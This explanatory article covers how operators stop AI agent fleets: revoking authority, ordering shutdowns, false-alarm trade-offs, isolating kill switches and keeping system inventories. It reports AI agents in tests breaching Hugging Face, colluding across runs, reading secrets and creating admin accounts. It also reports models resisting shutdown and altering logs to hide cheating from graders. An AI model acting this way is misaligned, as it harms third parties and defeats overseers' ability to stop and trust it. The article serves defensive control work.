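Both kinds of error were common in Liu and colleagues' tests of VERA. The researchers ran 25 small LangGraph workflows 20 times each and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. The simple cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7 per cent of withdrawals. A cascade confined to one organisation did so in 49 per cent, but it missed an agent in all 880 cases where authority should also have ended in another organisation. VERA's rule was right every time, but this means little because the rule defines the right answer. The researchers also designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often real fleets share agents.

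The rule fits agents that need only one valid authorisation. If D needed approval from both B and C, it would have to stop when it lost either one, and the retailer would need a different formula. VERA also relies on other software to deliver each withdrawal.

### A shared worker with two sources of authority

D may still hold a task that B gave it a minute before the withdrawal. VERA's rule determines whether D keeps its authority, but not whether that old task can take effect. Zhu and Wang use the example of a remote worker that serves two independent sources of authority to show why the second question is hard.

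At the retailer, the worker might be a payout program at the payments service. It sends refunds on the fleet's authority and supplier payments on the finance department's authority. At 13:59 an agent reserves €300 for a television refund and puts a message in the payout program's queue. At 14:00 the employee cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and watches the agent's program exit. All three steps succeed. At 14:01 the payout program reads the message and still pays the €300.

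The retailer can prevent the refund by shutting down the payout program, but that also stops the supplier payments. If the program keeps running, it sends the refund under its general right to make payments, which remains valid because of the finance department's authority. Zhu and Wang describe this as laundering, since the withdrawn authority still has effect through a legitimate program.

The solution is to record which authority each piece of work relies on. The payments service can then refuse the refund and let the supplier payments through.

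### From retired authority to a verdict

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to achieve what they call root-scoped authorization quiescence. Quiescence means that withdrawn authority can have no further effect anywhere in the covered systems. "Root-scoped" means that this applies to one original grant of authority, here the retailer's approval of the refund fleet, while work under other grants continues.

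The protocol has six steps:

1. Retire the authority. A central register marks the fleet's current grant, say number 7, as withdrawn, and nobody can issue or extend authority under it any more. In the same step, the register fixes the list of services to check and of messages in transit.
2. Find the work that depends on it. Each service lists the tasks, credentials, jobs and reservations that rely on grant 7.
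3. Fence every place that accepts effects. The payments service starts refusing anything that relies on grant 7, including work that began earlier.
4. Account for every message that was in transit between services when the register retired the grant.
5. Collect a signed report from each service on its fence, its remaining work and the messages it sent or received.
6. Combine the reports into one verdict.

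Steps 1 and 3 cannot happen at the same instant because the register and the payments service are separate systems. Suppose the register retires grant 7 at 14:00:00 and the payments service installs its fence at 14:00:05. If the payout program submits the €300 refund at 14:01:00, the fence blocks it. If the program submits it at 14:00:03, the payment goes through, and the payments service must issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence. The verdict can still be "quiescent", since the payment is on record and grant 7 can cause no new ones. Recovering the €300 is a separate task.

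Step 4 is necessary because accurate reports from individual services can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. For example, a refund message may have left the retailer's outgoing queue but not yet reached the payments service's incoming queue, so both queues are empty. Each message therefore has its own identifier, and each time a message is sent, that sending must match exactly one outcome: a listed task accepted the message, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals would be unsafe because a lost message and a duplicate of another would cancel out.

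The verdict takes one of three values:

- **Quiescent:** every listed service has reported, every fence is in place, and every task and message has an acceptable ending.
- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of a live problem, such as an unaccounted message or a payment that the service accepted after its fence.
- **Indeterminate:** there is no such evidence, but some of the information is missing, out of date or contradictory.

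A known problem takes precedence over missing information, so if one refund is known to be still live and another service hasn't replied, the verdict is "not quiescent". Neither "not quiescent" nor "indeterminate" ever becomes "quiescent" just because time has passed. Staff have a particular item to close when the verdict is "not quiescent" and have to find out more when it is "indeterminate".

Some of the work may be able to continue under another grant. If the finance department can approve refunds on its own authority, it can take over the €300 refund, but only by making a new decision that covers that payment and nothing else. If the refund needed approval from both the fleet and the finance department, withdrawing grant 7 would end it.

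Each fence makes the retailer safer as soon as the service installs it, even before the verdict. The verdict determines when staff can truthfully report that the fleet has stopped.

### Seventeen tests and eleven assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol in 17 cases.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The worker acknowledged a cancellation, with no other control | 2 | Late effect accepted in both |
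| Authority retired, but no fence | 1 | Late effect accepted; not quiescent |
| Authority retired and fence installed | 2 | Late effect refused; quiescent |
| As above, with a restart or a program holding outdated records | 2 | Late effect refused; quiescent |
| Work moved to a second, valid authority | 1 | Work continued; quiescent |
| Two effects accepted before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; quiescent |
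| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A service that reveals nothing, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Invalid or conflicting changes to authority and records | 4 | Refused |

The late effect got through in three cases, none of which had a fence. In both these and the fenced cases, the worker had scheduled the same effect before anyone intervened, then acknowledged the cancellation and presented the effect anyway. Retiring the authority without a fence did not stop the effect, because retirement only prevents new grants. The fence did stop it, which agrees with Khan's results for a gate around a single framework.

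The tests otherwise check that the program follows its design. The worker was a real, separate process, but its effects were harmless entries in a local file, and no payments service, MCP server or A2A agent took part. A second program, written separately, agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the bookkeeping is sound, but the tests don't show whether any actual provider can supply the reports that the protocol needs.

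The proofs are also conditional. They establish that the protocol never wrongly reports "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold, which amount to the following:

- All grants of authority go through the register, and neither its changes nor the services' records disappear in a crash.
- Nobody can forge the evidence.
- Every task and message has a record of the authority it relies on, and a transfer to another authority happens in a single step.
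- Every place that accepts effects has a working fence and a complete record of what it accepted.
- The list of services and routes is complete.
- Every message between services has one recorded sending and one recorded ending.

Showing that a verdict of "quiescent" will eventually be reached also requires assuming that every service eventually responds and that the remaining work is finite and will finish.

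For the retailer, the completeness of the list is the most doubtful of these, because an unlisted job, such as the nightly retry, could still pay refunds after a verdict of "quiescent". The protocol at least requires someone to write the list and to mark a service as unknown when its reports are missing.

### A service with no status query and no fence

Suppose the fleet also orders gift vouchers from an outside company, whose system accepts orders but offers no way to check them, block them or find out when they are final. If the retailer suspends the fleet at 14:00, it cannot tell whether the company has already issued every voucher or is holding a €40 order for its next batch at 18:00.

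If the retailer reports "quiescent" while an order is waiting, it is wrong, but if it never reports "quiescent" for such a company, it can't confirm the stop even when nothing is left. Zhu and Wang prove that no method restricted to this evidence can avoid both mistakes, and that "indeterminate" is the only safe verdict. Better monitoring by the retailer would not help, because the other company holds the missing information.

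The company could solve the problem by offering a reliable list of open orders, a fence, a final receipt for each order or an enforced expiry. If it guaranteed to drop any order it had not filled within 24 hours, the retailer could confirm the stop the next day. Without any of these, the retailer can only limit the damage, for example by paying from a prepaid balance. If that balance were €500, the company could issue at most €500 of vouchers after the stop, but the verdict would still be "indeterminate".

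Many partners will fall between these extremes. An A2A agent can report the state of a task, which is a limited form of status query. But the A2A Protocol is meant for agents that don't expose their internal state or tools, so the courier's agent could show a task as cancelled without revealing that it had delegated part of the work. The retailer should find out what a partner can report before the fleet starts sending it work, because the retailer can do little about a gap in that reporting during an emergency.

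### The order of shutdown

Stopping an agent can set off new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. An engineer at the retailer who is worried about outages might set up a backup program that pays all waiting refunds if the fleet has been silent for five minutes. If an employee then terminates the fleet at 14:00 because of fraud, about 150 requests will have built up by 14:05, and the backup program will pay them all, including the fraudulent ones, at a cost of €6,000.

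This arrangement starts an action when the signal ends, whereas a dead man's switch stops a machine. Terminating the agents triggers it, and so does revoking a token or cutting a network connection that they need to send the signal.

Lu proposes disabling the triggered task before stopping the agent. If the agent supports a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. For both steps, the shutdown software needs a record of the work each agent started, delegated or scheduled, stored where the agents cannot change it. If the record is incomplete, the retailer may have to stop unrelated work too.

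Searching for triggers takes time, though, and refunds continue while the search goes on. The retailer should therefore block the effects before it does anything else:

1. Suspend the fleet, so that its authority ends and the gateway refuses its refunds.
2. Disable scheduled jobs and anything that a lost signal would trigger.
3. Hand any essential service to a replacement.
4. Cancel the tasks that outside agents and tools are carrying out, and keep their identifiers.
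5. Terminate the agents and revoke their credentials.
6. Check what is still running.

Step 1 protects the retailer from the backup program only if the gateway identifies the backup's refunds as the fleet's. The engineer should have the backup program issue refunds under the fleet's authority rather than through its own account. The fence would then block them even if someone carried out the later steps in the wrong order.

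Another reason to cancel tasks before revoking credentials is that the shutdown software might log in as the fleet. The A2A Protocol lets a caller list only the tasks its identity has access to, so revoking the fleet's credentials first would leave the software unable to find or cancel the remaining tasks. Giving the software its own access to the tasks would also solve this.

The retailer should revoke credentials at once if the agents have a route to the payments service that bypasses the gateway, because it loses money every second the credentials stay valid. It may lose track of some outside tasks or set off a trigger, but staff can deal with those afterwards.

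Lu recommends that a verifier independent of the shutdown software make the final check, looking for running programs, pending tasks and access that still works. In an emergency, this check happens after the stop to avoid delaying it. Lu's article concerns environments for testing AI systems and proposes designs without measuring them, but the dependencies it describes can arise in any deployed fleet.

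The verifier should also check any instructions, shared memory and settings that the agents saved or changed, because these can restart work after every program has ended. An agent at the retailer might have left a note in a shared file to finish a batch of 40 refunds the next morning. The managers need to find that note before they approve a restart, because a new agent could read it and pay the remaining refunds.

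## Deciding to stop, and keeping the switch out of the system's reach

Suspending the fleet starts the shutdown sequence, but a person or a piece of software must first decide to do it. If fraud runs for a week before anyone presses the switch, it hardly matters whether the switch takes two seconds or two minutes to work.

### People, fixed limits and anomaly detectors

A stop can begin with a person who notices a problem, a fixed limit on spending or activity, or an anomaly detector, which is software that raises an alarm when the agents' behaviour differs from their usual pattern.

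People understand context best. An employee might recognise a customer from an earlier fraud, or know that a surge in refunds follows a product recall. But people are slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents' mistakes are harder to spot when the agents act faster than anyone can review. The retailer's fleet issues 1,800 refunds an hour, so spending 30 seconds checking each one would occupy 15 employees full time.

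A fixed limit works faster and is easy to understand. The retailer could have the gateway suspend the fleet if it issues more than 60 refunds in any 60 seconds, twice the usual number. If a fault made the agents issue refunds ten times as fast, the fleet would reach the limit in about seven seconds, after issuing roughly 35 refunds worth €1,400. However, the limit would never be triggered if fraudsters obtained one in ten refunds while the total stayed at its usual level, which would cost the retailer €7,200 an hour.

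An anomaly detector might catch them, for instance by comparing each agent's refunds with the parcels returned to the warehouse. But it works by probability, so it will sometimes flag an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the fleet has 1,000 agents and the detector checks each of them every hour. It wrongly flags a healthy agent in 0.1 per cent of checks, which sounds very accurate. But it makes 24,000 checks a day:

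1,000 agents × 24 checks × 0.001 = 24 false alarms a day

If each alarm suspended only the agent concerned, and the errors were random, the detector would needlessly stop about half the agents at least once in 30 days. If each alarm suspended the whole fleet for ten minutes, the fleet would be down for four hours a day, delaying 7,200 refunds.

Real faults are much rarer than false alarms. If one agent develops a fault every ten days and the detector catches nine faults in ten, only about one alarm in 270 is real. An employee who has dismissed 200 false alarms may not look closely at the next one.

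The retailer could require two flags in a row before stopping an agent. This would cut false alarms from 24 a day to about one every six weeks if the errors were independent, but often they aren't, because whatever made a healthy agent look odd, such as a product recall, will probably last longer than an hour. Waiting for the second check also lets a faulty agent run for another hour. That is tolerable if only one of the thousand agents is faulty, since it pays out about €72 an hour, but if the whole fleet is faulty, an hour's refunds come to €72,000.

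### Throttling, removing tools and suspending

Since most of the detector's alarms will be false, its first response should do little harm if the alarm is wrong.

| Response | What happens to the flagged agent | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The gateway limits it to one refund an hour, about half its usual rate | Some customers wait longer |
| Remove tools | The gateway refuses its refunds, but it still answers customers' questions | Staff or other agents have to issue the refunds |
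| Suspend | It does nothing until two managers approve a restart | Its customers start again with another agent, and the managers spend time on a review |

The gateway has to enforce each of these. A throttle only slows the loss, so it works best with a limit on the size of each refund. If that limit is €500, an agent throttled to one refund an hour can lose the retailer at most €500 an hour.

The NCSC takes a similar approach to automated cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has outlined a way to estimate the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. These often advise a person rather than change a system directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cautioned that researchers still need better ways to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk. For example,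 slowing down an agent is probably safe if it handles refunds, but could lead to deaths if it routes emergency calls.

Staff shouldn't have to work through the milder responses in order. An employee who sees money going to fraudsters across the fleet should suspend the whole fleet immediately.

### When a person should confirm

Waiting for a person to confirm an alarm makes sense if the wait is likely to cost less than a needless stop. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss while someone checks it, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. Software should stop the system without waiting if:

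*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

A single agent issues about €12 in refunds in ten minutes. If a needless suspension also costs €12 in staff time, the software should suspend the agent on its own only when the alarm is more likely than not to be real. Only one alarm in 270 is real, so a person should check first, and the gateway can throttle the agent in the meantime.

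For the whole fleet, ten minutes of refunds come to €12,000. If a needless stop costs €600 in complaints and extra work, the threshold for stopping falls to about a 5 per cent chance of a fault. The fleet almost never doubles its usual rate without a fault, so the chance of a fault after an alarm from the fixed limit would be well above that threshold. The gateway should therefore suspend the fleet first and let people investigate afterwards.

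The formula overstates the case for stopping immediately because it assumes that every refund paid during the wait is lost. But it also counts only the retailer's money. If agents might be damaging another company's systems, *L* can be far larger than any loss in the operator's own accounts.

Confirmation also requires someone to be available. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests running agent experiments during office hours at first, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. If the retailer has no one to answer alarms at 03:00, its software needs permission to suspend the fleet without confirmation then.

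### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were part of tests of how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran mainly on a research model that the company never intended to release. The dates and UTC times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

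| Date | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | The service, which OpenAI then rebuilt, and the agents' credentials |
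| 7 July | The tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began to act on the alert | The active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach | The test itself, which could no longer start, and outside network access from the research environment |
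| 23 July | | All work involving that family of research models, according to internal reports |
| 25 July | | Training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI found another saved version from the same family | That version |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, because they had investigated an alert and knew which test was responsible. The activity may have looked normal because the test was meant to measure hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

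The alert on 19 July came 11 days and 12 hours after the agents first accessed the internet following the restart. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Stopping everything immediately would have shortened the whole period by only about 2 per cent, and the Hugging Face breach had already ended six days before the alert.

Those five and a half hours still mattered to OpenAI because, less than three hours after the alert, agents in a separate test run read 956 secrets, such as stored passwords and keys, from its own systems. At 16:48, one agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning.

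The stop on 5 July worked for a while, but OpenAI restarted too soon. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents in separate runs were working together, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The rule that a restart requires a known cause would help only if the people approving the restart had the investigation's full findings.

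OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. The last version of the model kept running for six days after staff reported that the whole family had been shut down. The company is now developing tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, so that responders don't have to track down each run during an emergency.

### How far outsiders have checked the timeline

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour independently in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say they covered 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods ended six days before the alert that led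 OpenAI to stop the tests, so the dates of detection and containment come largely from OpenAI's own account.

About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the summary of the review in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The article warns that tests of individual agents can miss what agents can do together.

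Anomaly detectors have the same weakness if they check only one agent at a time. If each of the retailer's 1,000 agents issued one undeserved refund a day, the retailer would lose €40,000 a day, but each agent's daily total would rise only from about 43 refunds to 44. The detector should also compare the fleet's total refunds with the total value of returned goods.

Outsiders can also provide the first warning. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI announced its own models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their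 agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by including identifying information in outgoing messages. A victim could then call the operator directly, but the operator would need someone on duty who can press the switch.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) the same month ended faster. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking skills. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It later found that by then, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had already taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The hour isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's five and a half hours, because AISI counts from discovery and its incident involved only one test.

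### A deadline for uncertain alarms

After the incident, OpenAI changed what happens when staff can't tell whether an alarm is real. Its monitoring software now checks the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

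This is a fail-closed rule for people. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless staff showed that it was safe to continue. The drawback is that the rule will stop more harmless experiments. A 30-minute deadline would be too long for the retailer, because the fleet could pay out €36,000 while staff were still deciding. The retailer could set a shorter deadline for fleet-wide alarms and have the gateway block refunds while staff investigate.

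OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time for the 30-minute rule to work. But this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and staff would still have had to judge the alarm correctly or follow the rule.

OpenAI also plans to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, and who may pause activity and approve restarting it. The retailer could write down similar rules, such as suspending the fleet whenever refunds go to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. An employee who sees this can then act without first deciding how serious it is.

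### Separate credentials, hosts and network paths

A kill switch has to work when the system it controls has gone badly wrong, so it should not depend on anything that system can change, overload or break. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Depending on what such credentials allow, an intruder might turn off a sensor or feed it false data, and staff would then have no reason to press the switch. In controlled tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

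Ordinary faults can disable a switch too. If the switch runs on the same server as the refund agents, an agent stuck in a loop might use up the server's memory and crash both. The switch, the status record and the gateway should therefore run on machines that the agents cannot log in to or run programs on.

The switch also needs its own credentials. If the agents' account can edit the status record, a faulty or hijacked agent could set the fleet back to active. If the switch and the agents share an account, revoking it to stop the agents would also lock out the switch.

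Finally, the stop command needs a network path that the agents can't fill with traffic or cut off. If the fleet is flooding the retailer's internal network with requests, a command sent over the same network may arrive late. Staff should also be able to reach the switch when the company's usual login system is down, perhaps through a separate management network.

Independence matters most when the retailer relies on several controls. Suppose a refund has to pass both the gateway and a separate check at the payments service, and each fails to enforce a stop one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if both checks depend on the same server, and an intruder controls that server in one emergency out of 100, both fail at least that often.

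OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the incident and advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls. It is adding two separate layers of network restrictions around risky work and preventing that work from changing its own network limits.

The records that trigger a stop need the same protection. In the tests, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors read. At the retailer, the detector should read refund records from the payments service, because the agents can't edit them.

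### Cutting off the network and the model

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The agency recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, whether they detect an incident themselves or someone else reports it.

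Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to restrict network access quickly and disconnect agents from the service that runs the model. The operator needs both controls, because cutting off the model doesn't block refunds already requested. An agent without network access can also keep planning and may act as soon as the connection returns.

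How hard it is to cut agents off from the model depends on where the model runs. If the retailer uses a model over the internet, a single network rule could block both the model and the payments service. If the model and the agents run on the same server, the agents can still reach the model after the server's outside connections are blocked. The NCSC's strictest level of network restriction combines a locally hosted model with no external access, so an operator at that level still needs a separate way to cut the agents off. The NCSC advises keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model service apart where possible, which gives the operator a connection to cut.

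The NCSC also advises naming the people responsible for each agent's activity and giving them real-time monitoring. For riskier uses, it recommends human oversight alongside technical controls. People who approve each action in advance can refuse a harmful one. If they only watch and intervene, which the NCSC calls "human-on-the-loop", whether they can prevent harm depends on how soon they notice the problem and how quickly the switch works.

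### Attackers who press the switch

Anyone who can press the switch can cause an outage. If a thief stole one employee's login and suspended the refund fleet, €72,000 in refunds would go unpaid every hour until the managers restarted it. The thief could then press the switch again. Requiring a second approver for every stop would prevent this, but it would also delay stops in real emergencies.

The retailer should also restrict the stop credential to suspending the fleet, so that a thief can delay refunds but cannot issue them or restart the agents. Each person should have their own credential, so that the managers can cancel a stolen one without taking the switch away from everyone else. Cancelling a stop credential should require two people, because an attacker who could do it alone might disable the switch before starting a fraud.

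The service manager needs a credential that can stop the refund fleet, but one that can stop every AI system in the company is far more useful to a blackmailer. The retailer should give company-wide credentials to fewer people and store them more securely.

An attacker may not need a login to stop the fleet. Someone who knows that 61 refunds in a minute will suspend it could send a flood of genuine-looking requests. The retailer could reduce this risk by limiting how many requests each customer can make and by having staff issue urgent refunds while the fleet is suspended. Raising the refund limit would make such an attack harder, but the fleet could then pay out more during a real fault before it was suspended.

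### Components that falsely confirm a stop

An attacker who wants to keep the fleet running and controls one of the three gateways can make that gateway report that it is refusing refunds while it continues to pass them. A digital signature doesn't help, because it shows only which gateway sent the report, and the attacker can use that gateway's signing key. Staff who trust the report may turn to the investigation while a third of the refunds still go out.

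The payments service's own records are safer evidence, because the attacker would have to break into that service separately. If those records show a new refund from the fleet after all three gateways have reported that they are refusing refunds, staff should block the fleet at the payments service and treat the gateways as compromised.

OpenAI used outside evidence in a similar way on 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's systems in its investigation. Neither company had to rely on logs from machines the agents had controlled.

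A compromised component shouldn't go back into service just because it responds to commands again. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were affected, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. The retailer should likewise rebuild a gateway that gave a false confirmation and replace its signing key before the managers approve a restart.

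## Tracking a system through its life and retiring it

A kill switch can stop only the copies of a system that its operator knows about. OpenAI's staff, for example, overlooked a saved version of a research model when they shut down the rest of its family after the Hugging Face incident. Operators try to avoid this by keeping an inventory of every AI system they run. The inventory records each system's operational status, along with other details that help staff find everything the status is supposed to control.

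### What each entry is for

| Entry | At the retailer | The stop that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every running copy | 950 agents in the main fleet and 50 in a separate pilot | An employee suspends the main fleet, and the pilot keeps paying out €3,600 an hour |
| Named owner and deputy | The service manager and the person who covers for her | A bank reports fraud at 03:00, and nobody who answers knows whose system it is |
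| Model version | The exact release that each copy uses | The provider warns of a fault in one release, and staff can't tell which systems to suspend |
| Tools and credentials | A payments key, an email account and a voucher account | Staff revoke the payments key, and the agents go on ordering vouchers |
| Dependent services | A warehouse program that waits for each refund before restocking | The stop also halts the warehouse, and someone restarts the fleet to get it moving |
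| Review date | 1 December | The list was correct in January but omits a copy that an engineer added in June |
| Dated history of status changes | Who suspended or restarted the fleet, when and why | A manager finds the fleet suspended, sees no reason and approves a restart with the fault still there |

Staff can work out some of this during an emergency, but the fleet pays out €1,200 for every minute they spend looking. IF4IT's *Lifecycle and Status attributes for the AI Agents Inventory*, a template for company records, adds the date of the last change to an agent's instructions, tools, safeguards or model. An agent that has changed recently may need a new approval. The template suggests taking this date from the platform that runs the agent, which is more reliable than asking someone to type it in. It also includes a decommission plan, so that staff know in advance how to remove an agent's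 access.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a useful example of a dated history. Its *Model deprecations* page gives each model's current state, the date of the retirement notice and the date the model stops. A customer can see that Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August, 61 days later.

However, Anthropic also updates old entries. For a model it retired in October 2025, it now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out 11 months later. That helps customers who are still choosing a replacement, but the entry no longer shows what Anthropic recommended at the time. The retailer needs its history to show what the managers knew when they approved a restart, so its staff should add new entries rather than change old ones.

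### What auditors found in official inventories

Audits of US government agencies give some idea of how incomplete inventories can be. They count AI use cases, a broad category that includes meeting summaries and fraud detection as well as agents, so they don't show what share of agents is unregistered.

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers all 82 AI use cases the US Department of Agriculture had listed as operational. The department requires a senior official to authorise each system before it operates, and staff to keep the documents in a central security register. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 had neither an authorisation nor an entry in the register. Of the remaining nine, two lacked required documents in the register and seven met both requirements.

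A security team that began its search in that register would therefore have missed 89 per cent of the AI use cases that another part of the department had already listed. The AI list may also have gaps. The department compiles it once a year by asking the people responsible for AI projects to report them, and the inspectors could not verify that it was complete.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, often added AI use cases to its internal inventory late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found 126 active use cases in the inventory in June 2025. Work on 43 use cases had begun before August 2022, but they were not listed until 2023 or later. One project, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, began in November 2022 and was added in June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changes in the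 rules about what to list. Several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases were missing from the inventory.

The IRS inventory labelled nine use cases as permanently retired and 14 as temporarily paused, a distinction that cannot be recorded in the government's public inventory. GAO thought both figures might be too low because of cuts at the IRS during 2025. One research unit lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI. When that many people leave, some projects may stop without anyone recording it, and others may continue with a former employee still listed as the owner. The retailer could prevent the second problem by having a departing owner's manager assign each system to someone else before closing the owner's account.

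An agency can also deploy and retire a system without ever listing it in a public inventory. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration published none of the inventories that federal rules required from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven use cases, all of which officials described as in early development. The list could not have included the machine-learning tool that the agency deployed in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, because, as FedScoop notes, the agency has since discontinued it.

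These auditors checked records, not kill switches, so the danger to an emergency stop is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because staff cannot deliberately suspend a deployment they don't know exists.

### Keeping the list complete

If the retailer updated its inventory once a year, a new agent that started on a random date would go unlisted for six months on average. Monthly updates would cut this to about two weeks but would still depend on people remembering to report their agents. A better method is to require registration before an agent can work. The payments gateway can block refunds from any identity missing from the inventory, which gives whoever built the agent a good reason to register it.

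An agent that uses an employee's login or another system's key could still operate without an inventory entry. Staff can look for such agents by comparing the inventory with records that someone else keeps. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage by API key and model. If a key appears in the export but not in the inventory, an unlisted program is using the model. Staff can likewise check the payments service's list of active credentials for unlisted access to the money.

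The Department of Agriculture plans to use a checklist for every IT purchase to confirm that any AI involved is in the inventory. It also plans to review authorised systems when they gain AI features. This review matters because an ordinary software update can add an agent to a product the department bought years ago.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a trading function that it had stopped using nine years earlier but never removed. No AI was involved, but the same sequence of mistakes could easily happen with an agent. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

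Knight's order router split each customer order, or parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the company moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything called it.

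In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

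| 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 | An internal system began sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled"; 97 arrived before the market opened |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market |
| In one attempted repair | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the flag then started Power Peg on those too |
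| After about 45 minutes | The orders stopped, after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

Those trades came from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a $3.15 billion short position in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute of trading. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

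Knight received warnings by email, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees also saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so the person watching had to know it already.

The attempted repair best shows why a rollback cannot replace a kill switch. Returning to a program's previous version helps only if that version is safe, and here it contained the fault. Staff could have disconnected the router from the trading venues without understanding the cause, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. The retailer's equivalent is to make the payments service refuse the fleet's refunds before staff look for the bug.

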